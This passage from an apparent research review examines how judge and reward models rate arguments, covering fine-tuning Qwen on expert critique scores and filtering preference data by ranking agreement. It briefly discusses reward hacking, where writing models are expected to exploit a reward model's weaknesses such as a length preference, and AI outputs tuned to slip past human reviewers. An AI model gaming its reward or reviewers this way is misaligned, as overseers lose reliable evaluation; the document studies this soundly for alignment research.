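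The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained on each training set for three epochs (passes through the data). Fine-tuning reduced the ranking error on the test critiques in all five splits. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and rated each critique three times.

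One of the training sets helped a lot despite containing only 343 critiques. This fits the view that fine-tuning draws on judgement the model already has. But a few hundred examples may also be enough for a model to learn that critiques in a certain style usually get low scores.

Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at those that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

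| Who wrote the bad critiques | Number | Average score before fine-tuning | Scored 0.9 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% → 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% → 0% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen rated about 17 of the 58 worthless model-written critiques (29%) as excellent, compared with about 4 of the 42 human-written ones (10%). Qwen may have treated fluency or confidence as a sign of quality. The difference could also come from how the critiques were selected. If the team picked some of them partly because judge models had overrated them, Qwen would tend to overrate them too, whatever their style. The post describes this selection as fairly weak and notes that nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular, but the difference still isn't a clean measure of how much the style of model-written text raises Qwen's ratings.

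Training would also have taught Qwen to give lower scores in general, because the average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was only slightly above 0.3. That alone might have caused the fall to 0%, by stopping Qwen from giving any bad critique 0.9. But lowering every score equally wouldn't change the order of the critiques, so it can't explain the lower ranking error.

### Did the judge learn more than style?

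A judge that had learned only to mark down model-written critiques would also have a lower ranking error. Testing on five splits doesn't rule this out, because they all come from the same dataset, and a pattern that runs through the dataset will help the judge on every test set.

The researchers therefore tested their judge on rewritten critiques. It kept its advantage over the original Qwen, and it rated the rewrites very close to how it had rated the originals. This is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised phrases common in weak critiques. If the rewriting also gave human and model critiques a similar style, the judge could no longer have relied on wording to tell them apart.

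But rewriting also barely changed the original Qwen's ratings, and the model still gave many worthless critiques very high scores. Whatever misled it must therefore have survived the rewriting, at least in most cases. A judge whose ratings don't depend on exact wording may still not be following the argument.

The post acknowledges that the judge could be relying on cues that survive paraphrasing. Length is one candidate, since a faithful paraphrase of a long critique will usually be long too, and the long critiques by team members were almost always strong. A judge that gave higher scores to longer critiques would therefore do well on both the originals and the rewrites. The number of separate points, their order and the amount of detail can also survive paraphrasing.

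Some of these cues are partly matters of substance. For example, a critic may object that a position ignores "complexities" but not name any. Every paraphrase of that objection will be just as vague, and under the experts' guide such generic points should usually get little credit. A judge that learned to mark down vague objections would be right to do so, even if it still couldn't find a mistake in a detailed argument.

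Translation changes the wording much more than paraphrase does. On Mandarin versions of the critiques, the fine-tuned judge beat the original Qwen in three splits but did worse in the other two. Its ratings also varied more between English and Mandarin than between the originals and English rewrites. In the two splits where it did worse, at least some of what it had learned seems to have been tied to English.

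The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained a judge for twelve epochs on one split. They set aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor progress, which left 262 critiques to train on instead of 343.

| Ranking error on that split | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

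Longer training roughly halved the original error in English and cut it by 44% in Mandarin, nearly closing the gap between the two languages. However, the longer run didn't test the two splits in which the Mandarin results had got worse. On the split it did test, the judge was already better than the original Qwen after three epochs. The further improvement makes it more plausible that the other two splits would recover too. A preference for length would also carry over in translation, because a long critique in English is usually long in Mandarin.

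A better test would compare critiques of similar length by the same kind of author. For instance, if fine-tuning also reduced the ranking error among human-written critiques of about 200 words, neither the kind of author nor length could explain the improvement. The judge also stopped overrating bad human-written critiques, which is encouraging because a rule against model-written text alone wouldn't explain it. But that rule combined with generally lower scores could explain both rows of the table.

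Overall, the evidence suggests the judge learned something more general than the wording of its training examples, probably including some ability to recognise empty or mistaken objections. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from following the reasoning.

This matters more if the judge is used as a reward model, which the researchers describe as a natural next step. They expect writing models to exploit its weaknesses. The early work on length suggests how that could happen. Reward models were trained on data that only slightly favored longer answers, and the writing models trained with them wrote much longer ones.

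### Expert labels and persuasive labels

The judge learned from experts who deliberately gave low scores to critiques that sounded good but failed. These critiques serve the same purpose as the counterexamples in the experiments by Cruz and colleagues, but only because the experts labelled them correctly.

The experiment therefore doesn't show what a judge would learn from persuasive but weakly reasoned critiques with high ratings. If a developer had used the original Qwen's scores as labels, for example, many worthless critiques would have been labelled excellent. A judge might still have learned to recognise good reasoning from the remaining examples, as the results on weak-to-strong generalisation suggest, or it might have learned to overrate such critiques.

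Longer training might do harm if the labels were less reliable, because the judge could learn to copy their mistakes, as the students often did in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. After twelve epochs, the judge's ratings matched its training labels almost perfectly, and it performed best of the three versions on new critiques. Those labels came from experts, so fitting them closely mostly meant learning good judgement. Researchers could test the effect of less reliable labels by having crowd workers rate the same critiques, training a second copy of Qwen on those ratings, and comparing both copies with the experts.

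## How filtering by ranking agreement works

A developer who can't get enough expert ratings may have to use cheaper ones and try to remove the mistakes, for example by keeping only the data on which two rankings agree.

### Who has proposed it

No one seems to have published a proposal to filter arguments by comparing a ranking for persuasiveness with a ranking for logic. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ranked the same debaters both ways, but they did so to compare the rankings. For training, they suggest only that future work should add "logical quality signals".

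The closest method is Repeat Ranking, which *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) applied to general chat data. Devine collected answers from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. GPT-4 then ranked each set of seven answers five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came top in all five rankings. Devine fine-tuned a small model on the best and worst answers to the prompts with the most consistent rankings, and it tended to do better on a chat benchmark than a model trained on all the prompts.

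Devine's reason for filtering was that GPT-4 ranks answers inconsistently when they are about equally good, and a model may learn little, or even get worse, if it is trained to treat one of two similar answers as good and the other as bad. This is a different problem from having a rater who consistently prefers the wrong answer.

Researchers who study arguments have used related filters. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) uses a set of forum arguments from which researchers had discarded the pairs that annotators disagreed about, and treats the remaining pairs as free of noise. In *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) instead checked whether the choices were consistent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. They report that this check worked better than filtering pairs by annotation confidence.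 But the raters in both cases judged how convincing the arguments were, so the filters couldn't remove a preference that the raters shared.

### The procedure

Applied to arguments, the method would have five steps:

1. Collect several arguments on the same question.
2. Rank them twice, using different raters or different criteria.
3. Compare the two orders.
4. Keep the data on which the rankings agree and discard the rest.
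5. Fine-tune on what is left.

The test for agreement depends on the type of training. To train a reward model or train directly on preference pairs, a developer would keep each pair of arguments that both rankings put in the same order. For imitation training, the developer would keep arguments near the top of both rankings.

A filter can also keep or discard whole rankings. *K-Sort Eval* (2026), which evaluates image-generating models, compares rankings of four models with the order of the same models on an overall leaderboard. It keeps a ranking only if the correlation is at least 0.75. If the two models in the middle have swapped places, the correlation is 0.80, so it keeps the ranking, including the mistake. If the order of three models is wrong, the correlation falls to 0.40 and it discards the ranking.

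*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an alternative to filtering that keeps all the data but gives less weight to unreliable raters. A rater's reliability score depends partly on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the question's wording or the order of the options changes.

### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It compares every possible pair of items and counts how many are discordant and how many are concordant, meaning that both rankings put them in the same order. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

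τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated.

Suppose readers rank five arguments for persuasiveness in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a logician ranks them B, A, E, C, D. Five arguments make ten pairs. The rankings disagree about three of them:

- A and B, because A is more persuasive but B is more logical
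- C and E, because C is more persuasive but E is more logical
- D and E, because D is more persuasive but E is more logical

The other seven pairs are concordant, so τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. A filter on pairs would keep those seven, but a filter on whole lists could discard all ten. *K-Sort Eval* uses Spearman's correlation, which is 0.6 here, below the paper's threshold.

In a real example, Robinson and colleagues held 192 debates on a UK political topic between 13 students and nine set-ups of language models, such as GPT-4o with and without a search tool. Crowd workers compared excerpts for persuasiveness, which gave one ranking of the 22 debaters. Wins under the rules of a formal theory of debate gave the other. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters (38.1%) in opposite orders, so tau is about 0.24.

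This result doesn't show that persuasive debaters reason badly. A debater lost by conceding or by withdrawing its opening claim, and each language model judged for itself whether it had done either. A stubborn model could therefore rank highly for logic. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't test whether the rankings disagreed more than they would by chance.

Tau does not measure how far apart the items are. *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024) gives the example of three texts that score 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99 on one scale and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on another. Tau is 1 because the order is the same, even though two of the texts are excellent on the first scale and all three are poor on the second. A filter based only on order would give a reversal between two nearly equal arguments the same weight as one between an excellent argument and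 a worthless one. The ranking error described above for rated critiques avoids this because it gives larger reversals more weight.

Tau also doesn't show which ranking is wrong. If one of them is trustworthy, it can serve as the standard for the other. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), which is about using language models to produce charts and insights from data, measures how well several judge models' rankings match a consensus of four experienced annotators. It then picks the judge that matches best, but doesn't filter any training data.

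### Two raters with the same instructions

The simplest version compares two people's answers to the same question, or one person's answers on two occasions. This removes many careless mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

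As a rough model, suppose that each person has a settled preference about each pair and reports it with probability p, independently each time. The two reports match if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. A single judgement would then reflect the person's settled preference 80% of the time. Among the pairs on which the two judgements match, the figure rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. The cost is about a third of the data.

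But repeating the question doesn't help if the settled preference is itself for fluent text. In the earlier illustration, raters scored texts by 0.4s + 0.8f plus noise, where s is substance and f is surface features, and the top tenth averaged 0.70 for substance and 1.40 for surface. If a second rater uses the same weights with independent noise, and the developer keeps only the texts that both raters put in their top tenth, about 5.6% of texts pass. These average 0.84 for substance and 1.67 for surface, so the surface average is still about twice the substance average.

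A stricter filter wouldn't change this ratio. The two raters differ only in their noise, so both scores contain 0.4s + 0.8f, which weights surface twice as heavily as substance. The small gain in substance comes mostly from keeping fewer texts, since the top 5.6% according to one rater alone would average 0.81 for substance.

Language models can also act as the raters. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, keeps a training pair only if three judgements by language models are unanimous. Human annotators reached a consensus on 62% of a sample of kept pairs and 38% of a sample of discarded ones, so the filter seems to have removed many pairs that people also found hard to decide. But grammar is much easier to check than an argument, and the same filter would keep a pair if all three judgements favoured one text for its polish.

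### Ordinary raters and experts

A filter can work better if the second rater makes different mistakes. Suppose the second rater is an expert who reverses the ordinary rater's weights, scoring texts by 0.8s + 0.4f plus the same amount of noise. Texts that both raters put in their top tenth now average 1.38 for both substance and surface.

| Texts kept | Share of the pool | Average substance | Average surface |
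|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater's top tenth | 10% | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| In the top tenth of two ordinary raters | 5.6% | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| In the top tenth of an ordinary rater and an expert | 4.2% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Expert's top tenth | 10% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Expert's top 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.71 | 0.85 |

Filtering by agreement between an expert and an ordinary rater works much better than using two ordinary raters, but the expert alone does better still. The texts in the expert's top tenth have slightly more substance than the filtered texts and half as much surface, and there are more than twice as many of them. Requiring the ordinary rater's approval mainly removes well-reasoned texts that are plainly written. A developer who knows which rater is the expert would therefore do better to use the expert's ratings alone.

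Ordinary raters can still save the expert's time. If they read everything first and pass on only their top tenth, the expert reads a tenth as many texts. The result is the same as in the third row, as long as the expert applies the same standard as before.

Agreement is more valuable when the raters are equally good but have different tastes. Suppose that one rater likes long texts and another likes a confident tone, that length and tone are unrelated, and that each rater gives substance a weight of 0.4 and the favoured feature 0.8. Only about 1.6% of texts rank in the top tenth for both raters. These texts average 1.24 on each of substance, length and confidence. The top 1.6% according to the first rater alone would average 1.01 for substance and 2.01 for length. Requiring agreement therefore weakens each rater's bias, but the selected texts are still longer and more confident than average.

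### People and a judge model

Developers already check existing labels against models' judgments on a large scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a filter that keeps a preference pair only if its original label matches the choice of a trusted reward model and the choice of either a prompted judge or the team's best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to score 20,000 examples from public datasets. They discarded those where its score differed from the existing label, leaving about 14,000. Some of the original labels in such datasets come from models, so these filters sometimes compare one model's judgment with another's.

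How much this filtering helps with arguments depends on whether people and judge models are fooled by the same texts. Some overlap is likely, since both crowd workers and reward models favoured confident answers in the studies described above.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about using AI systems for AI safety research. It warns that errors in different pieces of research will be correlated, because the AI systems share weights, training processes and data, while human researchers share biases. Two copies of the same judge model would therefore be a poor check on each other, even if they always agreed.

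A summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists two further problems. The first is that AI systems are likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, which would help this filter if it also applied to their mistakes as judges. The second is that when training rewards a model for satisfying human reviewers, the mistakes that remain tend to be those the reviewers are least likely to catch. Arguments written by such a model could be the ones most likely to get past the human half of the filter, leaving only the judge model to catch them.

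### The missing counterexamples

A more basic objection is that, even if both rankings are perfect, the filter removes every pair that could have shown the reward model that style isn't enough. Suppose readers always rank by persuasiveness and a logician always ranks by logic. In every pair that passes the filter, the more persuasive argument is also the more logical one, so a reward model can fit all the remaining pairs by style alone.

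In the five-argument example, the developer could train a reward model on three sets of pairs. The table shows how many labels the model would match in each set if it scored arguments only by style or only by logic.

| Training pairs | Matched by following style | Matched by following logic |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, with the more persuasive argument marked as better | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The seven on which the rankings agree | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
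| All ten, with the more logical argument marked as better | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The filter removes three persuasiveness-based labels that would have taught the model to prefer the weaker argument. But style now predicts every remaining label, whereas it would predict only 70% of labels based on logic. Research on shortcut learning suggests that the model would then rely on whichever is easier to detect, style or logic, and that is probably style. The filter has also removed all the counterexamples that might have corrected this.

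Filtering the debaters in the same way would be especially wasteful. The student who ranked first for logic ranked only 15th for persuasiveness, so the filter would remove all 14 pairs that set this student against a more persuasive debater. It would keep only the seven pairs in which this student was also the more persuasive debater.

It is also odd to use a reliable logic ranking only as a filter. A developer who has one could use it to label all ten pairs, as in the last row of the table. The filter makes more sense if the developer doesn't trust either ranking enough to use it alone.

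Some evidence from other tasks suggests that pairs on which raters disagree are useful. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports better summaries when the reward model's training data covers a range of agreement levels, rather than only high agreement. Anugraha and colleagues also followed their agreement filter with one that works in the opposite direction, removing examples too easy to teach much. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each of the 14,000 remaining examples five times without written reasoning, and they discarded those it got right every time, leaving about 4,000. For arguments, a similar step might remove many of the pairs that a model can get right from style alone, but it couldn't restore the discordant pairs that the agreement filter had discarded.

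### What can be said for the filter

The best reply to this objection is that the discarded pairs rarely have perfect labels. If the discordant pairs in a real dataset are mostly mislabeled, they will teach the model to prefer bad arguments rather than serve as counterexamples, so it is better to discard them.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides some support for filtering by agreement. It used several reward models to measure how strongly each label in a preference dataset was supported, divided the data into ten equal groups from weakest to strongest, and trained a new reward model on each group. In the two weakest groups, the original reward models on average favoured the answer that the label rejected. Models trained on those groups did worse than guessing when tested on other pairs. Models trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate, and those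 trained on the remaining six did much better.

Removing the weakest groups would therefore remove labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Many of those labels are probably mistakes, but if most raters preferred polished answers, others could come from careful raters who chose plain but better answers. A reward model trained on those labels could do badly on test labels from the other raters, even though the careful raters were right.

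The objection is also weaker for imitation. A model trained by imitation doesn't use comparisons, so it isn't affected by losing the comparisons in discordant pairs. It needs good examples, such as arguments that rank highly for both logic and persuasiveness, like A and B above. The model will learn their polish too, which does no harm if it also learns to produce equally good reasoning. But it can learn the style without the substance. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained learned ChatGPT's confident tone without gaining its accuracy. An agreement filter wouldn't prevent this, because sound examples can still be beyond the model's ability.

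Developers can also have experts recheck a disputed label instead of keeping it as it is or discarding the pair. When the experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues gave very different scores, they discussed the disagreement. An expert who had missed something could add a revised rating, and the dataset kept both ratings. The main rater also rechecked the critiques on which her scores differed most from those of the strongest judge models. Rechecking takes expert time only for texts with conflicting ratings, and it turns some of them into correctly labelled counterexamples.

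## Whether agreement marks good reasoning

Filtering by agreement helps only if raters who agree are right more often than raters who disagree. This is hard to check for arguments because they have no answer key. Researchers therefore need a substitute, such as scores that experts settle on after a long discussion.

### Experts before and after discussion

Cooper and colleagues ran such a test on 52 critiques from LMCA, their dataset of rated critiques. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, at first without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

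The table shows how far each expert's scores were from the average of everyone's final scores. The overall score counts for half of this distance, and more specific scores, such as correctness and clarity, count for most of the rest. The ranges run from the closest expert to the furthest.

| Average distance from the final average | Critiques that everyone rated | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
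| Experts after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

Across the whole set, every expert's scores before discussion were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the final average is made up of their own revised scores. On the critiques that everyone rated, the furthest expert's scores before discussion were almost as far from the average as GPT-5's.

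The experts agreed more about order than about exact scores. Their first ratings had ranking errors, as described earlier, of only 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average. GPT-5's error was 0.068 ± 0.07, so this small test can't establish how much worse it was.

Much of the improvement may not have required discussion. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own scores before seeing anyone else's. This reduced her distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult ratings by judge models while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. Some of her first ratings also dated from earlier versions of the scoring guide, so part of the gain may come from applying the newer version.

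The largest initial disagreements usually arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some were about whether a line of argument worked at all. Large gaps in the correctness scores often arose simply because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true.

Discussion reduced all but three of the large disagreements to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one of the three, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another depended on how compelling they found a thought experiment, and the third on whether the position had already taken the critique's point into account.

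Experts can agree for bad reasons too. These six used the same guide, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. But the experts largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is some evidence that they judged the argument rather than rewarding conclusions they liked.

### Consistent judgements about convincingness

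The evidence for filtering crowd workers' ratings is weaker. Potash and colleagues used 71,840 pairs of short passages from the web, with both passages in a pair arguing for the same side of an issue. They had five workers per pair choose the more convincing passage. An algorithm then combined the five answers into one label and estimated how certain that label was.

The researchers tried two filters on the training data. One removed individual pairs with uncertain labels. The other removed all the passages for a search query if their labels formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They then trained a small model to rank passages and measured Kendall's tau between its rankings and the workers' on new topics. In a second version, they gave pairs with more certain labels more weight in training.

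| Training data | Share removed | Tau, pairs count equally | Tau, pairs weighted by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Without uncertain pairs | 43% | 0.436 | 0.451 |
| Without cycles | 61% | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| Without uncertain pairs or cycles | 48% | 0.431 | 0.455 |

Removing cycles gave the best result in both columns, despite discarding the most data. (Using both filters discarded less because dropping uncertain pairs first broke up some of the cycles.) But the gain was small. If every test query had two passages, a rise in tau from 0.419 to 0.464 would mean ranking 73% of the pairs correctly instead of 71%. Weighting by certainty achieved more than half of that gain without discarding anything.

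The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to predict a PageRank score calculated from each passage's wins and losses, removing cycles lowered tau from 0.408 to 0.392. They had also removed uncertain labels and cycles from the test data, so the test measured how well the model predicted the kind of label that the filters keep.

None of this shows that consistent labels reflect better reasoning. A worker who always chose the longer passage would never produce a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. The instructions also encouraged workers to consider features other than logic by telling them to look for facts and citations of authority figures, and to use writing quality to break ties.

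The ranking model added up numerical representations of a passage's words and scored the total, so word order made no difference. It would have given "the streets are wet because it rained" and "it rained because the streets are wet" the same score. Although it learned better from the filtered labels, it can't have learned to recognise a valid inference.

### Agreement between reward models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a more recent test on general preference pairs. The developers used reward models to check the labels in public datasets, keeping a label if the models agreed with it and reversing it if they didn't. People then judged a sample of the kept and reversed pairs.

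| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama-based model | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma-based model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Project's best model at that stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on labels that people had verified | 84% | 88% |
| Project's best model and the verified-label model | 86% | 92% |

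Combining the two older models was no better than using one of them, though it should have helped if their mistakes had been independent. Suppose that 60% of the original labels were right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Agreement with the Llama-based model raised the odds to 2.23, and agreement with the Gemma-based model raised them to 2.57. With independent mistakes, agreement with both would have raised the odds to 2.23 × 2.57 / 1.5, or about 3.8, so 79% of the kept labels would have been right. The actual figure was 71%, which suggests that the two models made mostly the same mistakes. Both came from the same developer's earlier series, so they had probably learned from similar data.

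The model trained on verified labels did much better alone than the two older models together. Adding a second model raised agreement on kept pairs by only 2 points, which could be chance. Rater quality therefore mattered much more than the number of raters that agreed.

In the developers' tests, a reward model trained on the original labels after eight rounds of data collection averaged 72.2 across several benchmarks. The average rose to 74.2 when the filter cleaned the labels using only a reward model and language models, and to 79.0 when it cleaned them with the help of human-verified examples.

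Human involvement alone didn't help much, though. In a separate experiment, a reward model improved by 0.4 points when people checked the labels after reading just the conversation and the two answers. It improved by 3.2 points when people also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines, run code and consult other language models. People without these aids were in much the same position as crowd workers who rate a short argument but can't check its premises.

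The evidence on length is less direct. One benchmark has three conditions, ranging from easy, where style favours the better answer, to hard, where it favours the worse one. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model scored 97.0% on easy and 86.5% on hard, while an older model of the same size scored 70.5% and 49.3%. But the smallest new model, trained on the same cleaned data, fell from 90.3% to 54.8%, so clean data alone wasn't enough to make it resistant to style.

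The Qwen-based Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested appear to belong to this newer series, and they may have overcorrected for length. Neither result isolates the effect of the filter, because the newer models also differed in training data and, in some cases, starting model.

A filter can also introduce a preference for length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a method that uses reward models to choose training data. If those models favour long answers, the selected data will skew long. The paper proposes training the reward models on a balanced mix of pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did, and adding a length penalty.

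Lamparth and colleagues report that human annotators in several data-collection projects tended to choose the longer answer, so filtering for agreement among people could also favor longer answers. But they cite work in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer, perhaps because some of those prompts needed a detailed reply.

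### When judge models share a mistake

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judge models often agree because they respond to the same surface features. In their study, 32 language models each completed 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each scored every text at 11 randomness settings, producing 105,600 evaluations.

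For each writing model, the researchers calculated how closely the judges' scores for its 100 texts correlated, then compared this agreement with the model's average score. With randomness set to zero, the rank correlation between agreement and average score across the 32 models was −0.513, so the judges tended to agree less about models they rated more highly. For example, the judges' scores correlated at 0.89 for a basic version of Qwen3-30B, which averaged 3.91 out of 10, but at 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average, 7.77.

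Song and colleagues take this as a sign that surface features are enough to judge weak texts but not strong ones. There is a simpler explanation. Suppose each judge's score is the text's true quality plus independent noise. The correlation between two judges is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

A weak model's output may range from nonsense to a decent essay, and almost any judge can rank those. If quality has a variance of 4 and each judge's noise has a variance of 1, the correlation between two judges' scores is 0.80. If a better model writes more consistently, so that quality has a variance of 1.5, the correlation falls to 0.60, although the judges are just as accurate.

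The study shows that agreement depends partly on how easy the texts are to tell apart. Filtering by agreement would probably keep many easy comparisons and discard many difficult ones. The study doesn't measure this directly, because it correlated scores for different tasks and didn't compare rival answers to the same prompt. It also has no human ratings, and its measure of quality is the average score from the same three judges.

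Song and colleagues also asked the judges to recall relevant knowledge, consider their own likely biases and write a scoring guide before rating a text. This reduced agreement in every condition shown in the main comparison, and the researchers conclude that much of the original agreement was superficial. But each judge wrote its own guide, so they may have disagreed because they were scoring different qualities. When the researchers gave the judges the same five headings, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.54 for one writing model and from 0.25 to 0.70 for another.

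Individual cases are more convincing evidence of shared mistakes. In one task, a model wrote an investor pitch for an education company in China. The pitch predicted rapid growth in after-school tutoring revenue, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. The judges originally gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. After they were made to recall relevant knowledge, GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7 and Claude 6.5, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

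A filter would have kept this pitch as a good example when all the judges were wrong, and might have discarded it once two of them noticed the problem. Song and colleagues chose the case from those with the largest disagreements, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Checking can also lead to agreement. All three judges gave a financial report almost identical low scores, from 4.53 to 4.68, even though they wrote their own guides, because they had all noticed its invented sales figures. Agreement seems more informative here because it came from identifying the same specific flaw.

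### Disagreement as information

LMCA deliberately added model-written critiques on which its best judge models disagreed, rather than filtering them out.

An expert with limited time can learn more about the judges by rating a critique they disagree on than one they agree on. If one judge gives a critique 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the expert's rating will show which. If both give it 0.2, the expert's rating will often just confirm that score.

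This method can't find mistakes that all the judges share. For example, the Aunt Dahlia critique would not stand out if every judge had given it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues partly addressed this by also adding critiques that the judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a similar way to focus labeling on a reward model's weaknesses. The developers compared the model's predictions with human-verified labels. If the model got a pair wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs to label next. If it got the pair right and gave the correct label a probability of 0.6, they looked for four, and at 0.9 they looked for one.

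Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the text or the question. As Song and colleagues note, the language researcher Barbara Plank has argued that disagreement between human annotators carries information about how difficult or ambiguous an item is. For example, one position in LMCA is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them.

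A rater could score the critique on its initial appeal or take those objections into account. The raters tried to balance the two but didn't always agree on how. Discarding the critique would hide the ambiguity, and averaging the scores could produce a label that matches neither interpretation. A developer could instead add the missing context to the position or clarify the scoring guide.

Another approach is to use disagreement to learn about the raters. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats it as the result of biases towards a feature that the developer names in advance. If the feature is length, a simplified version of the model is

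rater's score = quality + (m + d) × length

where m is the average bias of all the raters and d is how far this rater differs from the average. Training removes the average bias and uses the differences to describe individual raters.

But comparing raters reveals only d, because their disagreements would stay the same if every rater's preference for length increased by the same amount. A developer who treats all of m as bias assumes that length never makes an argument better, which is often false. A method based on disagreement, like a filter based on agreement, therefore cannot identify a shared bias without outside information.

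### The cost in data

An early experiment illustrates the trade-off between the quality and quantity of training data. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solve problems step by step. They kept the solutions that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned much smaller models on them.

This is a type of agreement filter. It checks that the model's conclusion matches a known answer, but doesn't check the steps. The researchers read solutions to a set of multiple-choice questions about dates and found wrong or misleading reasoning in 28% of the solutions that had passed the filter.

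They then removed these solutions by hand and repeated the training. The small models did 5–11% worse than with the original filter, because they had fewer examples. When the researchers reduced the originally filtered set to the same size, the models trained on hand-checked examples did 5–8% better. The dataset had only 258 training questions and 111 test questions, so a difference of 5 percentage points would be about six test questions.

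The researchers could also avoid the shortage by generating eight solutions per question instead of one and keeping those with correct answers. This raised the accuracy of the largest of their small models on the date questions from 60% to 84%, a much bigger change than either filter made. A developer who can generate many candidate arguments can therefore be stricter about which ones to keep, although someone still has to check them.

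These models are now obsolete, and newer results give less support to keeping doubtful examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncleaned preference pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small starting set. Training on about 290,000 cleaned pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Pooling the popular public datasets also scored slightly lower (68.9) than using the best one alone (69.4). These results concern reward models trained on preference pairs, so they may not apply to models that learn by imitating written reasoning.

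Discarding disputed pairs still wasted useful data when the developers had a reliable way to correct them. When they reversed the labels that their human-guided process had rejected and added those pairs back, the average score rose from 79.0 to 83.0. Without human guidance, doing the same raised the score only from 74.2 to 74.5.

### Which kinds of agreement have support

Agreement is best supported as a mark of good reasoning when the people who agree have checked the argument independently and can explain their scores. The experts who rated LMCA critiques agreed in this way, and most of their remaining differences had identifiable causes. Agreement with a reward model trained on carefully verified labels is also well supported for general chat data, but much of its value comes from the people who verified the labels.

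The evidence that consistent choices by crowd workers mark good reasoning is weaker, since removing inconsistent choices only slightly improved predictions of what the workers found convincing. The evidence for agreement between similar reward models is even weaker, because the second model added nothing in the one comparison above that tested it.

None of these filtering experiments used arguments chosen to be persuasive but weakly reasoned. The passages that Potash and colleagues collected may have included some such arguments, but nobody scored their logic. LMCA contains critiques that sound good but fail, along with expert ratings, but its creators used it to evaluate and train judges rather than to test an agreement filter.

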